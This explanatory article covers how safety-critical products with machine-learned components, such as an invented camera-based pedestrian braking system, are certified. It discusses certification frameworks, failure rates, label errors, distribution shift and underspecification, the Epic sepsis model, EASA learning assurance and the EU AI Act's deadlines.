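# Certifying AI systems that learn from labelled data or work under human oversight

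## What does it mean to certify a system that has learned from data?

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an independent assessor, that a product meets stated safety requirements for a stated use. Airliners need certification before they carry passengers, and many medical devices and industrial machines need it before sale. Certification covers only the stated use, so an autopilot certified for cruising is not automatically certified for landing.

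The rules behind these findings were developed for machines that engineers design part by part and software that programmers write line by line. Many products now also contain a model, which is software whose behaviour comes from examples. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers on the problem and found that no method yet existed for certifying such software, if certification means written assurance from a third party. Regulators have since published a good deal of guidance, but they have mostly tried to fit trained systems into the older framework, so that framework needs explaining first.

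### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under type approval, a public authority examines a design before sale, and its approval covers every copy built to that design. In the United States, the manufacturer of a large aircraft must show, by analysis and where necessary by ground, flight or simulator tests, that the design complies with each rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then decides whether it does. In the European Union, a national authority approves a type of car after tests on a specimen, and the manufacturer vouches that each car it builds matches that type.

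In third-party conformity assessment, a notified body, usually a private testing organisation designated by an EU member state, checks the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the assessment procedures available under EU product law, which are called modules and lettered A to H. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own design without outside involvement. In module B, a notified body examines the design, and a further module must then cover production. Legislators intended module A for simple, low-risk products, but manufacturers of certain toys and machines may use it if they follow harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has officially recognised) that cover all the relevant safety requirements.

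Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles by declaring that they meet federal safety standards. No federal official approves a model before it goes on sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests samples afterwards, investigates defects and can order a recall. This is not certification under the strict third-party definition. An outside examiner may therefore check the same car before its first sale in Germany but only after it is on the road in Michigan.

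### A camera that brakes for pedestrians

An invented example is a car that detects pedestrians with a camera and brakes for them. Carmakers have sold similar systems for years as automatic emergency braking. The camera takes 30 images a second. A neural network, which is a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, draws boxes around possible pedestrians in each image and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. Hand-written code then tracks the boxes from image to image, estimates the time to impact and controls the brakes.

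The manufacturer intends the system for town streets at up to 60 km/h, by day or under street lighting, without heavy snow or fog. These stated conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). A driver sits at the wheel and can override the system by steering or accelerating.

A hazard is a system state or behaviour that can lead to harm. This product has at least two: it can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake hard when no one is in the way while another car follows close behind. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it is, so the two hazards may carry different risks even if they occur equally often. If the manufacturer lowers the score at which the car brakes, the car will miss fewer pedestrians but brake for more shadows.

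### Certifying conventional software

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out the usual steps in order. Engineers first identify hazards and their causes, estimate each hazard's likelihood and consequences, and choose a safeguard against it. They turn the safeguards into written safety requirements, build the system to meet them, and test whether it does. Maintenance and monitoring continue after sale, and in some industries the file of evidence goes to a certifier.

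In 1982 the FAA began assigning probabilities to aircraft failures, because aircraft had so many interacting safety-critical systems that checking one fault at a time was no longer enough. The current version of its guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sorts failures by their worst effect and sets a maximum average rate for each class. The last column below gives the matching assurance level, which is how rigorous the evidence for a component must be.

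| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest accepted rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
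| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The billion comes from a simple division. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of fewer than one accident per 10 million hours and assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Each condition then gets a hundredth of the budget:

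$$\frac{10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

The figure of 100 is an assumed round number. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly meeting its target, would miss the overall objective by a factor of ten.

These targets apply to large aeroplanes, and no road regulator imposes them on cars, but a car fleet illustrates their size. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, accumulate 300 million hours a year. In that fleet, a fault at the "major" rate would occur about 3,000 times a year, and one at the "catastrophic" rate about once in three years.

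Even if a system meets the target failure rate, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Designers have to assume that any one component will fail on any given flight, however reliable it is. The FAA treats a good calculated rate as some evidence of compliance, to be considered alongside engineering judgement.

It is hard to assign a failure rate to software. A wire or a pump wears out, and engineers can measure how often. A programming mistake is present from the start but does no harm until a particular input triggers it. The FAA therefore distinguishes a failure, which stops a part from working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Exhaustive testing can find the errors in a simple device. For a complex one, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states the system can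 be in, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. It accepts development assurance instead, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, done more rigorously when the consequences of an error could be more severe. Level A components get the most scrutiny and level E components almost none. A component's level describes this scrutiny and is not a measured failure rate, such as one failure in a billion hours.

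Each industry's standard defines what the rigour involves. Aviation software follows DO-178C. The general standard for safety-related electronics is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. ISO 26262's levels run from A (mildest) to D (strictest), the opposite direction to DO-178C's. DO-178C relies heavily on two techniques.

The first is tracing. Engineers derive the system's requirements from the aircraft's, and each component's requirements from the system's. Every piece of code then traces back to a requirement, and every requirement has a test.

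The other technique, structural coverage, checks how much of the code those tests exercise. Suppose a decision in the braking code triggers braking only when three conditions hold: a pedestrian is in the path, impact is less than 1.5 seconds away, and the driver is not already steering clear. At level A, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four of the eight possible combinations of true and false are enough, one in which all three conditions hold and the car brakes, and three in which a different single condition fails and the car does not brake. Level B requires only that tests make each decision come out both true and false, and level C that they run each statement at least once. If a line of code has not run after all the tests for the requirements, either a test or a requirement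 is missing, or the line should not be there.

All of this works for the code that commands the brakes, but an assessor learns very little from it about the neural network. The network's code is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and processing one photograph runs almost all of it. The network's weights determine whether it detects a child in a raincoat.

### Learning from labelled examples

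Supervised learning means fitting a model to examples whose correct answers, called labels, are given. To keep the arithmetic small, let the model judge only whether an image contains a pedestrian. The manufacturer collects *n* images, $x_1$ to $x_n$, with labels $y_1$ to $y_n$. The model $f_\theta$ turns an image into a score, and $\theta$ stands for all its weights. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far a score is from the label. Training searches for weights that make the average loss small:

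$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and 0.1 a loss of 2.303. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on three images and 0.1 on a fourth, the average loss is (3 × 0.105 + 2.303) / 4, or about 0.65. A training program computes how a small change in each weight would alter this average, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

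The formula contains no written requirement such as "detect a person crossing from behind a parked van". According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. The average also gives every image equal weight, however much harm an error on it would cause, unless engineers change the weighting.

A low training loss is useful to the manufacturer only if the model also does well on streets and people that were not in the training images, which is called generalisation. To estimate it, developers divide their labelled data. Of 100,000 images, they might use 80,000 as the training set, which determines the weights. Another 10,000 form the validation set, on which they compare versions of the model, decide when to stop training and choose the score at which the car should brake. The last 10,000 are the test set, which they don't use until those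 choices are final. If they adjust the model after seeing the test result and test again on the same images, they begin fitting the model to those images, and the new result will overstate how well it generalises. For safety-critical uses, the National Academies also want a separate team to run the final checks on data it has collected itself.

"Validation" means different things in machine learning and safety engineering. In machine learning, a validation set is a set of images used for tuning. A good score on that set does not establish that a system is fit for its purpose, which is what safety engineers mean by "validation", or that it meets its specification, which they call "verification".

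### Where the people are

"Human in the loop" can refer to jobs that have little in common. Some people label training data. For example, they draw a box around each pedestrian in an image and label it, and a missing or badly placed box can degrade the model. These people finish their work long before the product reaches a customer, and they cannot stop it from acting. A company that advertises human-in-the-loop training therefore hasn't said who monitors the product in use.

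Other people oversee a system by deciding each case. A radiologist who reads every scan and signs every report, with a model's suggestion alongside, is properly in the loop, since nothing happens until the radiologist approves it. The braking system could not work this way because there is no time to ask a person when a pedestrian is 1.5 seconds from impact.

Its driver instead monitors the system and can intervene, a role often called being "on the loop". The system acts by itself, so the driver can correct a mistake only if they notice it in time.

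The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the counterpart to the FAA, grades AI systems by how much they decide or act without a person. At level 0, a system automatically gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions (EASA, 2026). At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The agency adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks that the person have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

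The division of labour also determines who is responsible for what. In the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer as automation takes over tasks that people used to do. It never moves to the software, so the agency avoids calling such a system a copilot.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

The manufacturer of the braking system trains its network offline and freezes the weights before sale, so every car with the same software version has the same detector. The FAA calls this kind of system "learned AI" and expects to handle it within existing regulations, though with new methods of assurance. The manufacturer may record data from cars on the road and train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance again, which limits how often the manufacturer can release updates.

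An online learner keeps changing its weights while in use, so two cars that left the factory identical could differ within a week, and neither would match the version the assessor examined. Since nobody can qualify each version, assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards that as a research topic that may need new regulations, perhaps including recurrent certification.

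### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds to the product rules. It classes AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is a safety component, or is itself the product, and the product's own law requires a third-party conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the AI is still high-risk when the manufacturer follows harmonised standards and may therefore use module A.

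The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the first condition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify. The Commission's draft, which predates this amendment, includes the borderline case of software that tunes a gas boiler for efficiency. The software has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. The pedestrian detector qualifies on both grounds.

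High-risk status brings duties on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, among others. These duties apply directly to medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the amendment, machinery. The equivalent requirements for these products are to come through each sector's own law, and those for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

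That is also the new date for high-risk AI in products that the Act covers directly. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, have until 2 December 2027. Both groups gained time because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and confirms a grace period for existing designs. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of an X-ray reader before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the Act's high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design.

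## Where do the unpredictable hazards of trained systems come from?

People who call trained systems unpredictable can mean three things. One is that the output is random, so that the same image might produce a detection now and none a second later. This is rarely true of a frozen network, which gives the same image the same score on the same computer, apart from tiny rounding differences on some processors. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, call the outputs of trained models "neither random nor unpredictable", because they are consistent with the statistics of the training data.

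"Unpredictable" can also mean that nobody foresaw a behaviour, such as braking for a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus. Or it can describe errors that occur at a steady rate but can't be predicted case by case. Suppose the pedestrian detector in the invented braking system consistently misses 2 of every 100 pedestrians in large tests. The manufacturer can plan around that rate, but it can't tell whether the detector will miss the next person who steps off the kerb. Like programming mistakes, both kinds of fault are present when the car leaves the factory.

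### Gaps in requirements, data and labels

Some faults start with the requirements, which can leave out whole situations. For example, Uber's engineers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk when their test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Requirements can also leave out details that nobody thought important, such as clothing.

*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. The institute drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit road. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow under any of three lighting levels. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The dummies in the institute's standard rating test wear black shirts and blue trousers,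 so a car can earn a good rating without being tested with reflective strips.

The Honda also behaved oddly with white clothing, shedding 95% of its speed under 10 lux of street lighting but only 62% under 20 lux. Few engineers would have guessed that more light could make braking worse. IIHS does not know why the strips made two of the systems fail, and the cause may lie in the sensors or the surrounding code rather than in a trained model. Later cars generally do better at night. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, the motoring organisation AAA found that cars avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019. High-visibility clothing still had effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

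A complete requirement achieves little if the training images do not cover it. Training lowers the average loss, which depends mostly on common cases. If 10 of 1,000 pedestrians in the training images use a wheelchair, cutting the loss by 0.01 on each of the other 990 lowers the average more than cutting it by 0.9 on each wheelchair user. Test data from the same source will have the same gaps. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined a model that classifies skin conditions from photographs. Their test set had 2,619 cases of skin type III, a fairly light type on the six-point scale that dermatologists use, and only 109 of type V, which is brown. They considered 109 too few to measure the model's accuracy reliably.

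Wrong labels cause hazards more directly. If annotators overlook a pedestrian, training treats that part of the image as background. A network that correctly gives the person a score of 0.9 then has a loss of 2.303 instead of 0.105, and training adjusts the weights to make such a detection less likely.

For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had four well-known image collections relabelled, with at least 11 annotators judging each object. In two collections of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose by 5% (Cityscapes) and by 60% (KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348). The KITTI figure overstates the problem, because many of the added objects are tiny or lie in areas that the original annotators had deliberately excluded. Among KITTI objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, 961 were missing, equal to 2.4% of the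 original labels, and another 2,174 had badly placed boxes. Correcting the labels changed the measured performance of existing detectors but hardly changed their ranking.

Other driving data has similar faults. Counting only evident errors, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) lists 228 pedestrians whom the original annotators of one dataset missed and 156 with inaccurate boxes. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of the 46 scenes checked in a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. It also describes an internal audit that missed an unlabelled motorcycle close to a self-driving car.

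### Accidental cues and changed conditions

A model can learn from correct labels and still rely on the wrong part of the image. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. D'Amour and colleagues recount that a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious ones. The ink predicted the diagnosis well in the collected photographs because doctors had already judged the marked lesions. A test set from the same clinics would contain the same ink, so the model would pass. In use, however, the model is supposed to help diagnose lesions that no one has marked yet.

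The braking system could develop a similar fault if most of the pedestrians in its labelled data were on zebra crossings. The stripes would then raise the score, and a person on plain asphalt would get a lower one.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. The National Academies distinguish three causes: the product enters conditions that its training data covered poorly, the developers trained it on simulated data that differs from reality, or rare cases become common. The last can raise the error rate even if the model performs as before on each kind of case. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people walking upright and 20% of people crouching or lying down. If 2% of pedestrians are crouching or lying down, it misses 1.4% of pedestrians overall. If that share rises to 30%, as it might outside a festival, it misses 6.7%. Roads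 also change, and in 2026 several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a section of freeway closed for construction.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared its scores with patients' outcomes at the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

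Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model achieved 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts set to appear at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, so about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. It identified only 183 sepsis cases in which clinicians had not given timely antibiotics.

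Several causes probably combined. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the score partly reflected a suspicion the doctor already had. The labels were also doubtful. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model had these problems even though it was not a neural network but a logistic regression,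 which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. The 2026 study covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could get very different results. At those thresholds, 74% to 87% of flagged encounters were false alarms. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

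### Small changes in the image and in the hardware

A network may give different answers even when the camera and the scene stay the same. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart, with a phone that nobody touched in between. The photographs looked identical, but a small image classifier labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". The classifier gave the same answer whenever it was rerun on the same photograph, but faint camera noise had changed the image enough to change the label. People can also cause such changes deliberately, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign.

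The same researchers then placed five phone models in front of a screen in a darkened room and photographed the same pictures with all of them. They ran one frozen network on all the photographs. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures it was right with one phone and wrong with another. Each phone's average accuracy doesn't show this, because the network made a similar number of errors with each phone but on different pictures.

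Most of the differences came from how software turned the sensor's signal into a picture and compressed the file. Processing the same raw files with two different programs produced conflicting results for 14% of images, and saving them in four different formats produced conflicts for almost 10%. The researchers found no evidence that the phones' processors mattered much. Further training with added noise or with photographs from several phones reduced the instability by up to 75%. A manufacturer that buys a cheaper camera for its braking system may therefore change the detector's behaviour without changing the model's weights.

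Aviation has an extra step that can change a model's output. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers train models on powerful computers with software unsuited to aircraft, then run them on small embedded processors. Converting the model may mean storing each weight with fewer digits, which shifts scores slightly. Most detections stay the same, but a score just above the braking threshold may fall below it.

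### Fifty networks with the same test score

The faults described so far have causes that someone could in principle correct, such as a missing label or a changed camera. D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that chance in the training procedure also matters. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same data and program, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images, all 50 performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

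On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the networks' average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times its former size. Scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do well on degraded ones. On a separate collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 51% of images, compared with 25% for ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. A larger type of model, trained on far more data, was more accurate but showed the same pattern.

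The researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure do not determine which of many equally good models will result. Distribution shift alone would explain why all 50 networks got worse, but not why they got worse by different amounts.

They also found the effect in medical models. Ten models for detecting eye disease in diabetic patients differed only in the random starting point of their final stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the researchers calculated a less than 1 in 100 chance that sampling noise alone would produce a difference that large. An assessor who has approved a training procedure therefore can't assume that a second run will produce an equivalent model. To know how the system behaves under stress, the assessor needs evidence from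 the exact weights that the manufacturer will install.

### Errors on easy questions

The networks in those experiments are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger models are much more accurate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are also dependable. The researchers gave 18 recent language models 544 questions, some with images, that most people can answer without special knowledge. For one question, the model is shown a group of coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked each model every question repeatedly.

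The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Independent errors would explain part of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But a product in service has to be right every time, so the lower figure is closer to what a safety engineer needs. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

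Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text. The researchers built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday use. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so some of their inconsistency is literally random, unlike that of a frozen pedestrian detector. The results still show that success on hard problems is poor evidence of reliability on easy ones.

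### Why tracing and coverage do not find these faults

In conventional software, tracing and structural coverage would expose a rule to ignore people in reflective clothing, because its lines would match no requirement. A network contains no such lines, and changing one weight from 0.8 to −0.8 may ruin the detector without changing any instructions. Every image also sends numbers through all the neurons, the small units that each combine their inputs into one output, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain. Tracing also fails because, as Cofer (2023) observes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, neither the weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that anyone could trace to a specific requirement.

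Cofer, who works on assurance at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, gives the example of a network that Boeing developed to avoid mid-air collisions. Analysis confirmed that the network always turned the aircraft away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction. But the analysis also showed that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, a failure that counting executed code would not have revealed.

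Researchers have tried to develop better measures of test coverage. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which counts a neuron only if its output exceeds a chosen level in at least one test. Ten random inputs were enough to execute all the code of every network in the study, but they activated less than 34% of the neurons in any network, and under 4% in the driving networks. Neuron coverage is therefore harder to achieve than code coverage, but *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several such measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed and concluded that they are not a good indicator of fault detection.

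### Looking for hazards in advance

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A detector that misses a person in reflective clothing may have no malfunction at all, since every chip and every line of code works as its makers intended. Carmakers handle such cases under a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous for the system in question. Applied to the braking system, the grid might look like this:

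| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight and the car stops | A test shows that the car does not brake for reflective strips |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested carnival costumes, but the network detects them | Nobody has tested a person carrying a mattress, and the network misses them |

Developers try to reduce the number of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. For a known scenario, they can add training images, fit a radar or narrow the operational design domain, and then test again. To find unknown ones, they drive on public roads, run simulations and study accidents. Before the IIHS tests, reflective strips were probably an unknown hazard for many carmakers. Tambon and colleagues valued the preliminary version of the standard for recognising that an algorithm can work as trained but not as intended, but noted that it set no strict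 criteria for problems such as inputs unlike the training data.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a more methodical way to fill in the grid. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, here injuries to pedestrians and people in the cars, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including the driver, and show the commands each can give and the information each receives. For every command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe.

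| Unsafe braking command | Example | Possible cause to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car does not brake for a person in its path | Annotators left half-hidden pedestrians unlabelled |
| Given when it should not be | The car brakes hard for a shadow with another car close behind | Training images contained few long evening shadows |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The car starts braking half a second late | The score passes the threshold only when the person is near |
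| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car releases the brakes before it has stopped | The network loses the person for several images and the tracking code deletes the box |

In the last step, analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about and write requirements to prevent it. A car at 60 km/h travels 8.3 metres in half a second, while its camera takes 15 images, so they might limit how many consecutive images the detector may miss at a given distance. The method also covers people and interactions that a list of component failures would omit. For instance, a driver may switch the system off after many false alarms, even though no component has failed.

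Neither method can search the network. STPA leads analysts to the general event "the detector misses a person in the path", but it cannot identify which people, in which clothes and light, the current weights will miss. Analysts can add reflective strips or mattresses to the list only if they think of them, and retraining may create new blind spots without changing the diagram. New kinds of vehicle and clothing will also appear on the roads after the analysis is complete. A team can record 200 hazardous scenarios and still have no estimate of how many others it has missed, or how often a car will encounter one.

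## How are the training data and the training process checked?

Hazard analysis cannot list every pedestrian a network will miss, so regulators also examine how developers gathered the data and trained the model. EASA calls this learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to trained models. Under EASA's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the work must give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and tolerate disturbances in its input.

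Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the whole aircraft to single components, and tests run up the right side, each checking the requirements opposite it. In a joint project that ended in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight software, added a second V for the learning, making the drawing a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) lists its steps. Existing standards still cover the top of the W, where engineers set the system's requirements and later test the finished system against them.

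### The braking system, step by step

The team first turns the operational design domain into measurable conditions. The requirement needs a specific light level rather than "under street lighting", because a detector may work at 20 lux and fail at 5. It also needs a target, such as detecting 99% of pedestrians between 10 and 50 metres away. This step should catch missing situations, such as people crossing away from a crosswalk.

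The team derives data requirements from the domain. These specify which conditions the images must cover and in what numbers, how accurate the labels must be, and which camera must take the pictures. Comparing the requirements with the domain should reveal gaps, such as too few wheelchair users, and accidental cues, such as nearly all the pedestrians being on zebra crossings.

During collection and labelling, a second annotator can recheck a sample of images for overlooked people and badly placed boxes. The team also records where each image came from, who labelled it and whether it belongs to the training, validation or test set. A reviewer can use this record to spot leakage, where almost the same image is in both the training set and the test set. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the team should assign all the images from a street or town to the same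 set.

Before training begins, the team fixes the performance measures, their targets and the types of network it will try. It then logs every run, including the seed, so that it can reproduce the final model. With these rules, it should be possible to detect when a team trains 50 networks and lowers the target because none reaches it. Comparing results on the training and validation sets should also show overfitting, where a network has partly memorised its training images and does worse on new ones.

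The team then verifies the chosen model on the test set. It looks for patterns in the errors and checks how noise, blur and other small changes affect the scores. This step should catch any drop in performance on new images, as well as systematic errors. For example, a model might miss 2% of people overall but 20% of those who are crouching.

Engineers next convert the model for the car's own processor and repeat the tests there. They check whether rounding has pushed any scores below the braking threshold and whether the processor can handle 30 images a second. In aviation, EASA expects developers to document such a conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If they later change the processor, they have to analyse which checks to repeat, because the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

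The last tests cover the detector together with the camera, the tracking code and the brakes. If the network loses a person for three images, it may do no harm as long as the tracking code keeps the person's box, but it is dangerous if the code deletes it. An independent reviewer also checks the records to confirm that nobody used the test set for tuning and that the data met the requirements.

Teams usually repeat these steps. If testing shows that the detector misses crouching people, the team can collect more images and train again, but it must work out which earlier results still hold. If it studied the test images to diagnose the fault, for example, it needs new ones for the next test.

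### Counting the cells

To plan its data, the team might divide the braking system's domain into five types of weather (clear, overcast, light rain, heavy rain and light snow), four light levels (full daylight, low sun, bright street lighting and dim street lighting), six distance bands and three types of pedestrian (adult, child and wheelchair user). The number of combinations, or cells, is

$$5 \times 4 \times 6 \times 3 = 360$$

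If the team wants 100 labelled images in each cell, it needs 36,000, and every further factor multiplies that number. Labelling one runway image takes about 20 seconds, according to *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). The table is based on the assumption that a street image takes the same time.

| Factors | Cells | Images at 100 per cell | Labelling time |
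|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, light, distance, pedestrian | 360 | 36,000 | 200 hours |
| The same, plus 4 kinds of clothing | 1,440 | 144,000 | 800 hours |
| The same, plus 3 directions of movement | 4,320 | 432,000 | 2,400 hours |
| The same, plus 5 backgrounds | 21,600 | 2,160,000 | 12,000 hours |

Finding the images is harder than labelling them, because ordinary driving fills the cells very unevenly. Suppose that 1% of the pedestrian images that the cars record show light snow, 5% show dim street lighting, 1% show a wheelchair user and a sixth fall into any one distance band. If these factors are independent, the share of images that combine all four is

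$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in 1.2 million. The team would have to record some 120 million pedestrian images to get 100 for that cell. Alternatively, a camera taking 30 images a second could record 100 images of one wheelchair user in just over three seconds. That would fill the cell on paper, but with only one person on one street, so the team has to count separate people and places as well as images.

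Some cells stay empty however long the cars drive, either because the conditions rarely coincide, such as low sun and heavy rain, or because the situation is too dangerous to stage, such as a child stepping out a few metres in front of a moving car. For dangerous cells, the team can use dummies or computer-generated images, but then it has to show that the network responds to them as it does to real people. It can also remove cells by narrowing the domain, for example by excluding snow. An assessor might accept that a combination cannot occur, but if the team just hasn't encountered it yet, the data has a gap.

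A full grid would still cover only the factors that the team thought of. If the team overlooked reflective strips, all 36,000 images could lack them without leaving any cell empty.

EASA also distinguishes completeness, meaning that the data covers the whole domain, from representativeness, meaning that conditions appear in the data about as often as they do in use. The two can conflict. Suppose the detector misses 1% of adults, 2% of children and 10% of wheelchair users. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it misses 4.3% of people. On a street where 89% of pedestrians are adults, 10% are children and 1% use a wheelchair, it misses 1.2%. The second figure is the better estimate of performance in use, but a test set with those proportions might contain too few wheelchair users to reveal their 10% miss rate. A team can avoid the conflict by filling the cells evenly and then weighting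 each cell's result by how common that cell is in use.

### An early trial on a runway-landing system

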